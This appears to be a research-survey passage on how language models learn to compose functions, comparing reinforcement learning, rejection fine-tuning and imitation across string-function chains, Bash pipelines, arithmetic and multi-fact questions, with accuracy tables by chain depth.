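Worst-case results can be misleading in practice, as parity shows. Peng and colleagues recall Michael Hahn's 2020 proof that transformers can't recognize parity. The proof relies on assumptions that matter only for unrealistically long inputs, and other researchers then demonstrated transformers that compute parity reliably for all practical purposes.

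Explaining CWM's scores would require a theory of how accurately a trained model carries out each step on the strings it receives within a chain. Ram, Klinger and Gray (2024), in *What makes Models Compositional?*, come somewhat closer by relating generalization to how strongly a change in one input token affects the result. Inserting a character at the start of a string shifts every later character, which can change which letters the next function capitalizes. But their measure doesn't directly give an error rate for CWM.

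## Training experiments on composed tasks

A transformer with enough layers for a chain may still fail because it has had too little training in using one function's output as another's input. To test this, researchers take a model that can already compute the single functions, train it further on single functions or short chains, and measure its accuracy on chains longer than any in its training.

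### Learning the functions first

The string functions that Rahmani used on CWM come from an experiment of this kind, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the first stage, Llama was given the code of one function and tried to predict its output, ten times for each of 50,000 problems. The researchers kept the correct answers, except on problems that Llama always got right. They then deleted the code from the prompts and trained Llama on the remaining examples, about 116,000 in total. Training a model on its own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning. Afterwards, Llama had to recall, for example, that func_16 collapses repeated characters, whereas CWM could read the code of every function in its prompt.

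The second stage used outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model only for a correct final answer. Llama answered each problem 16 times, writing out its reasoning, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. Yuan and colleagues trained one version of Llama on single functions, another on chains of two, and a third on a mix. They split the functions into two sets, using one for this stage and the other for the tests. Llama had therefore learned the test functions in the first stage but had never been trained to combine them.

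| Depth of test chain | After RL on single functions | After RL on chains of two | Implied accuracy per step (chains of two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 90% | – | – |
| 2 | below 25% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | near 0% | 27–30% | 65–67% |
| 4 | near 0% | about 15% | 62% |
| 5 | near 0% | about 5% | 55% |

Llama was 90% accurate on single functions, so the product baseline predicts 81% accuracy on chains of two functions, but Llama scored less than a third of that. Training on chains of two closed much of the gap at that depth and also improved accuracy at depths Llama had not been trained on. Accuracy still fell faster with depth than independent errors would explain. A constant 80% accuracy per step would give 51% at depth three and 41% at depth four, well above the actual scores.

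Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the errors at depth three by type. Before training on chains, Llama ignored part of the problem in more than half of its answers and misinterpreted how the functions fit together in more than a third. After training, it never ignored a function and answered 28.1% of the problems correctly. Like CWM, it then made most of its mistakes in the steps themselves, mainly by getting a single function wrong (55%). That figure implies 70% to 75% accuracy per function when Llama interpreted the chain correctly, whether the 55% is a share of all answers or only of the wrong ones.

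One test problem asked for "vptqj" and "nar" interlaced, followed by "xbh" with its vowels removed, which gives "vnpatrqjxbh". After the first training stage, Llama interlaced the two strings, but swapped two letters and stopped there. The version with extra practice on single functions applied the vowel function to the interlaced string instead of "xbh". The two functions in this problem act on separate strings and the program joins their outputs, so some of the study's composed problems are not chains of the form f(g(x)).

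There is good evidence that Llama learned through RL with mixed practice to solve depth-five problems that it could almost never solve before. If RL had only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the starting model should have caught up when given many attempts at each problem. It did catch up at depths one and two, but at depth five the lead of the version with mixed practice grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

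Practice on string chains also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). After learning the basics of both tasks, Llama solved about 17% of the three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL on the mix of single functions and chains raised it to 35%. With four numbers, the version that had practised chains solved about 6%, and the others almost none. A version that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. Countdown requires searching for the right combination rather than following a fixed sequence of steps, so part of the benefit may have come from a general habit, such as continuing until every part of a problem is done.

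### Reward and imitation

Yuan and colleagues also trained Llama on the same two-function chains by rejection fine-tuning, in which each round trains on the latest model's correct answers. Its accuracy reached only 15% on new chains of two, versus 64% for RL, and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three, versus 27%. Its errors looked much like the starting model's.

One possible reason is that a model can reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. A few of these functions often leave their input unchanged, so a model can sometimes ignore one and still get the right string. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on these answers and discards the wrong ones. RL also rewards these answers, but it makes the shortcut less likely each time it fails.

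Yu and colleagues compared RL with imitation on their questions about historical dates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with two and four facts, using the same training budget throughout. The table gives the failure rates among items that passed the double gate, which ensures that the model reliably knew every fact.

| Training | Two facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% |
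| Imitating correct answers | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| Imitating reasoning traces and answers | 23.5% | 76.9% |
| RL | 4.2% | 24.5% |

Training the model to imitate reasoning traces led to lower scores than no training at both depths. The 7-point difference on four facts could be chance, because the untrained model's score there comes from only 53 items. The 52-point difference between imitation and RL is far too large to be chance.

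RL also did better than imitation in two other experiments. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program to write step-by-step solutions to sequences of operations on data structures. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce these solutions, worked well on problems of the same size but much less well on larger ones. Performance declined less with RL as the problems grew. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a small transformer that first learned chains of simple symbol replacements. RL then taught it to solve new problems that it had rarely solved before RL, even when given many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on but then stalled.

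Models can learn composition by imitation if the examples show every step correctly. Shin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B to write Bash pipelines, in which each command passes its output to the next. The model could use 118 of 119 commands individually but averaged only 5.2% on instructions that needed two to six of them. About 70% of its answers to these instructions contained only one command.

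To make training examples, the researchers asked the model for each command separately and joined the answers. "Output the first 5 lines" gave "head -5", and "sort in descending order" gave "sort -r", so the example for both was "head -5 | sort -r". After three rounds of training on such examples, with two, three and then four commands, the model averaged 88.1% accuracy. When it was trained instead on its own answers to the full instructions, its accuracy never exceeded 11% on pipelines of any length.

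The Bash results make it unlikely that composition generally requires RL. But the Bash task is easier than a string chain in one important way, because the model writes the commands without running them and so never has to work out an intermediate value.

### When RL fails to get started

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that RL didn't teach composition unless the model had already seen composed examples. They say this is in tension with the string results.

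The experiments used the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with results wrapping back to 0 after 10. Arbitrary symbols replaced the numbers so that the model couldn't rely on familiar sums. For example, starting from 7, the model might have to add 3 to get 10, add 10 to get 9, and multiply by 4 to get 3. Other problems gave the result and asked for the starting number.

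A composed problem linked several of these, with the answer to one becoming a number in the next. In one example, an unknown number times 5 equals 5, so that number is 1. In the second part, this 1 plus another unknown number equals 1, so the final answer is 0.

Before RL, one version of the model was trained on worked solutions that included two-part problems, and another was trained on solutions to single problems only. Both were then trained with RL on problems with three to five parts. The first version improved substantially, and the second didn't improve at all.

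Shin and colleagues found a similar limit with string functions. Their 14.2-million-parameter character-level model had already learned all 21 functions and all 441 ordered pairs. They then trained it with RL directly on chains of five functions, under the dataset controls described earlier. The model generated 80 million characters, enough for about a million answers the length of the earlier "bnqi" example. It produced no correct answers, so it received no rewards to learn from.

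A short warm-up changed this. The researchers gave the model one function at a time on 512 chains and joined its answers into complete solutions, of which 77% were correct. The model imitated these solutions for 24 updates before RL began. The table shows its accuracy on new chains, and results for shorter chains and for Python programs that combine three functions. Qwen3.5-2B wrote the Python programs.

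| Task | At the start | Direct RL | After warm-up | After warm-up and RL | One function at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings, five functions | 0% | 0% | 11.5% | 19.2% | 77.3% |
| Strings, four functions | 0.2% | below 3% | 38.7% | 50.1% | 85.4% |
| Strings, four length-preserving functions | 0% | below 3% | 47.5% | 61.7% | 90.0% |
| Python, three functions | 3.3% | 54.3% | 22.1% | 55.6% | 92.2% |

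Direct RL had twice the budget of the runs with a warm-up, but it succeeded only on the Python task, where the model could already solve a few problems. The warm-up mainly saved computation on that task, but the model learned the string task only with it.

The warm-up was too short to teach the model much about individual functions, and the starting model was already about 95% accurate per step when it received the functions one at a time. More likely, the model learned to continue for five steps, having only ever written one or two before. Even after this practice at the right depth, it solved far fewer chains on its own than when it received the functions one at a time.

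These findings mostly fit together if RL needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts gets at least one correct answer on 81% of problems, while a model that succeeds on 0.2% does so on only 3%. Llama could already solve many two-function chains when it had enough attempts, so RL had correct answers to learn from. Llama's original training had almost certainly included a lot of code with nested function calls, even though the first stage of the experiment contained none.

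Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, express this condition mathematically. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts contain a useful move, such as passing the first function's output to the second. Attempts with the move succeed with probability r₁, those without it succeed with probability r₀, and the overall success rate is r. Among successful attempts, the share that contain the move is higher than p by

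p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / r.

If the model makes the move in 20% of its attempts, and succeeds in 50% of attempts with the move and 5% of attempts without it, the move appears in 71% of the successes. Rewarding success therefore makes the move more common. But RL can't reinforce the move if the model never makes it or if the move makes no difference to the reward.

The arithmetic experiment may have failed partly because the model could earn rewards without reasoning correctly. There are only 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right 9% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used eight attempts per problem, so guessing would produce at least one correct answer on about half of the problems. If the model never linked the parts correctly, RL would have rewarded guesses and taught it nothing about composition.

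The RL problems also differed in difficulty. Llama was trained on chains of two, the shortest possible, whereas the arithmetic model was trained on single problems and then directly on chains of three to five. A fairer test of why the results conflict would give the arithmetic model two-part problems during RL, without showing it any worked examples first. If it still learned nothing, its small size or narrow earlier training would be a more likely explanation than problem difficulty.

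### Practising parts and practising sequences

He and colleagues more directly compared practice on single operations with practice on sequences. In one task, the model inserts 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence, it might next delete the item at position 0, giving [2, 4, 3], and then insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. Other tasks used search trees, heaps, hash maps and Bloom filters.

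One experiment compared two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained by RL for the same number of steps, one on single operations and the other on sequences of operations. For single operations, problem size was the amount of data the model started with, and for sequences it was the number of operations. Sizes ranged from 5 to 10 in training and went up to 30 in the tests.

Training on single insertions only slightly improved accuracy on sequences made up entirely of insertions. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, and accuracy stayed close to that of the model without this training as the number of switches between insertion and deletion grew. Training on sequences improved accuracy on both kinds of sequence, and the resulting model was about as accurate on single operations as the model trained only on those. The results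 for mixed sequences were similar with OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The difference was largest when the model had to build a segment tree, which repeatedly splits a list into parts and stores a summary of each. This task requires combining results from separate branches, rather than just updating the latest value. Every version was almost perfect on the single operations. On whole trees, the accuracy of the version trained on single operations fell quickly to nearly zero as the trees grew. The version trained on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply.

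For the same number of training steps, a model gets more practice from sequences of five to ten operations than from single operations. This extra practice may explain part of the advantage on lists. It can't explain the result on segment trees, because both versions had already mastered the single operations.

He and colleagues propose two reasons for the difference. Small errors build up over a sequence, and earlier operations produce data that rarely appears when a model is trained on one operation at a time. The second reason is a version of the harder-inputs explanation for CWM's string errors. If it is correct, training on sequences helps partly because it exposes the model to the values that sequences produce. Testing single operations on those values could show how much of the benefit comes from this exposure.

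*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. RL on two separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed both, which the training data deliberately left out. Some drop is expected, since a model with 69% accuracy on each skill and independent errors should solve about 48% of the combined problems. But in almost all cases, models that had mastered both skills still failed to combine them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training didn't reward composition.

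A model may also need to practise each function as part of a chain, even if it has practised chains of other functions. Shin and colleagues tested this by leaving 30 Bash commands out of all the training pipelines while still training the model on each one alone. The model could still write these commands correctly when asked for them one at a time. On pipelines of two to six commands, its average accuracy was 88% when every command had appeared in a training pipeline, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had.

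The model learned something general about pipelines, since 46% is far above the 5.2% it averaged on familiar commands before training. But much of what it learned was specific to the commands it had practised combining. Llama's 64% on pairs of string functions it had never practised together also shows substantial carry-over, but Llama might have done better on the functions from its chain exercises.

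Kong and colleagues studied the same question with string functions, and also varied how values passed between functions. For example, a function might receive the previous output or an earlier one. They trained models on problems with three functions and tested them on problems with four, in combinations absent from training. RL on composed problems produced the same accuracy on single functions as training on those functions directly, and also improved accuracy on the new combinations.

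Leaving a function or a way of passing values out of the RL problems created a weakness that was repaired by adding composed problems that used the missing part, but not by adding examples of that part alone. The models did best on new combinations when the worked examples before RL included every part in at least one composed problem, and the RL problems then combined those parts in new ways. This supports the idea that the worked examples make the model able to perform every necessary step, and RL teaches it when to use each one.

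### Practice at one depth and accuracy at another

How well training transfers to longer problems varies greatly between experiments. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on different numbers of facts. The heavier training used twice as many passes through the data and updated more of the model's parameters.

| Facts per training question | Training | Failures, 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
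|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | lighter | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | lighter | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | heavier | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | heavier | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Training on two and four facts cut the failure rate with four facts from 69.8% to 24.5% and helped somewhat with six. With eight facts, it fell only from 81.1% to 74.2%. The untrained model's score with eight facts comes from just 37 items, so a change that small could easily be chance.

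Adding eight-fact questions to the heavier training cut the failure rate on eight facts from 71.9% to 36.0%. This is the fairest comparison because the two runs otherwise used the same settings. The model could therefore do much better on eight facts, but training on six or fewer hadn't taught it how.

Training also changed how accuracy fell as the number of facts grew. Without it, accuracy beyond four facts fell no faster than independent errors would predict. After heavier training on up to six facts, the model failed 8.5% of the time on four facts. If each fact carried the same independent risk, it would fail about 16% of the time on eight, but it failed 71.9% of the time. Training therefore lowered the error rate mainly within the range it covered, and opened a much larger gap between predicted and actual failure rates beyond that range.

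The reward also gave points for using the right answer format, so part of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. But if formatting were the main cause, the failure rate on eight facts should have fallen much further, even without training at that depth.

In the arithmetic experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, training on short problems carried over well to longer ones for one task and poorly for another, with the same kind of model and the same range of numbers. One model studied worked solutions with two to five steps and learned to apply the steps in order. It then solved 97.1% of the problems with six to nine steps that gave the starting number and asked for the result, which is roughly 99.6% accuracy per step. Another model learned to find an unknown starting number by undoing the steps, beginning with the last. It was nearly perfect on the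 short problems but scored only 38.9% on the longer ones.

Harder intermediate values can't explain that drop, because every value is still one of the same 11 numbers. After further RL on problems with two to five steps, accuracy on the longer problems fell to 25.6%. RL on problems with six to nine steps raised it to 96.0%. Whether a skill carries over therefore depends on the procedure the model has learned, and training on longer problems can repair a procedure that fails on them.

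Training on very short Bash pipelines greatly improved accuracy on longer ones. Shin and colleagues' model solved 0.6% of six-command instructions at first and about 61% after one round of training on two-command pipelines. Training on three and then four commands raised this to 82.6%. Much of the early gain came from learning to write the right number of commands. Later rounds also improved accuracy on pipelines where the model could write each command correctly on its own, so it had become better at combining them.

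The same procedure worked less well on questions that need several facts from a set of passages, where one answer determines the next question. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model improved from 38.3% to 51.5% on four-step questions after training on questions with two, three and four steps. Some of this improvement came before training included any four-step questions. Errors in the training examples probably limited the gain, because the model answered the intermediate questions itself and only about two thirds of the resulting labels were correct.

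Small looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, generalized best to longer chains. After training only on depths 1 and 2, they were fully accurate at depths 3 to 30. Even 99% accuracy per step would give only 74% at depth 30, so their individual steps must have been almost free of errors. A looped model can use the same weights for every step, so a longer chain requires more passes but no new skill. The repeated layers that Zhang and colleagues used on two-step questions offer the same advantage.
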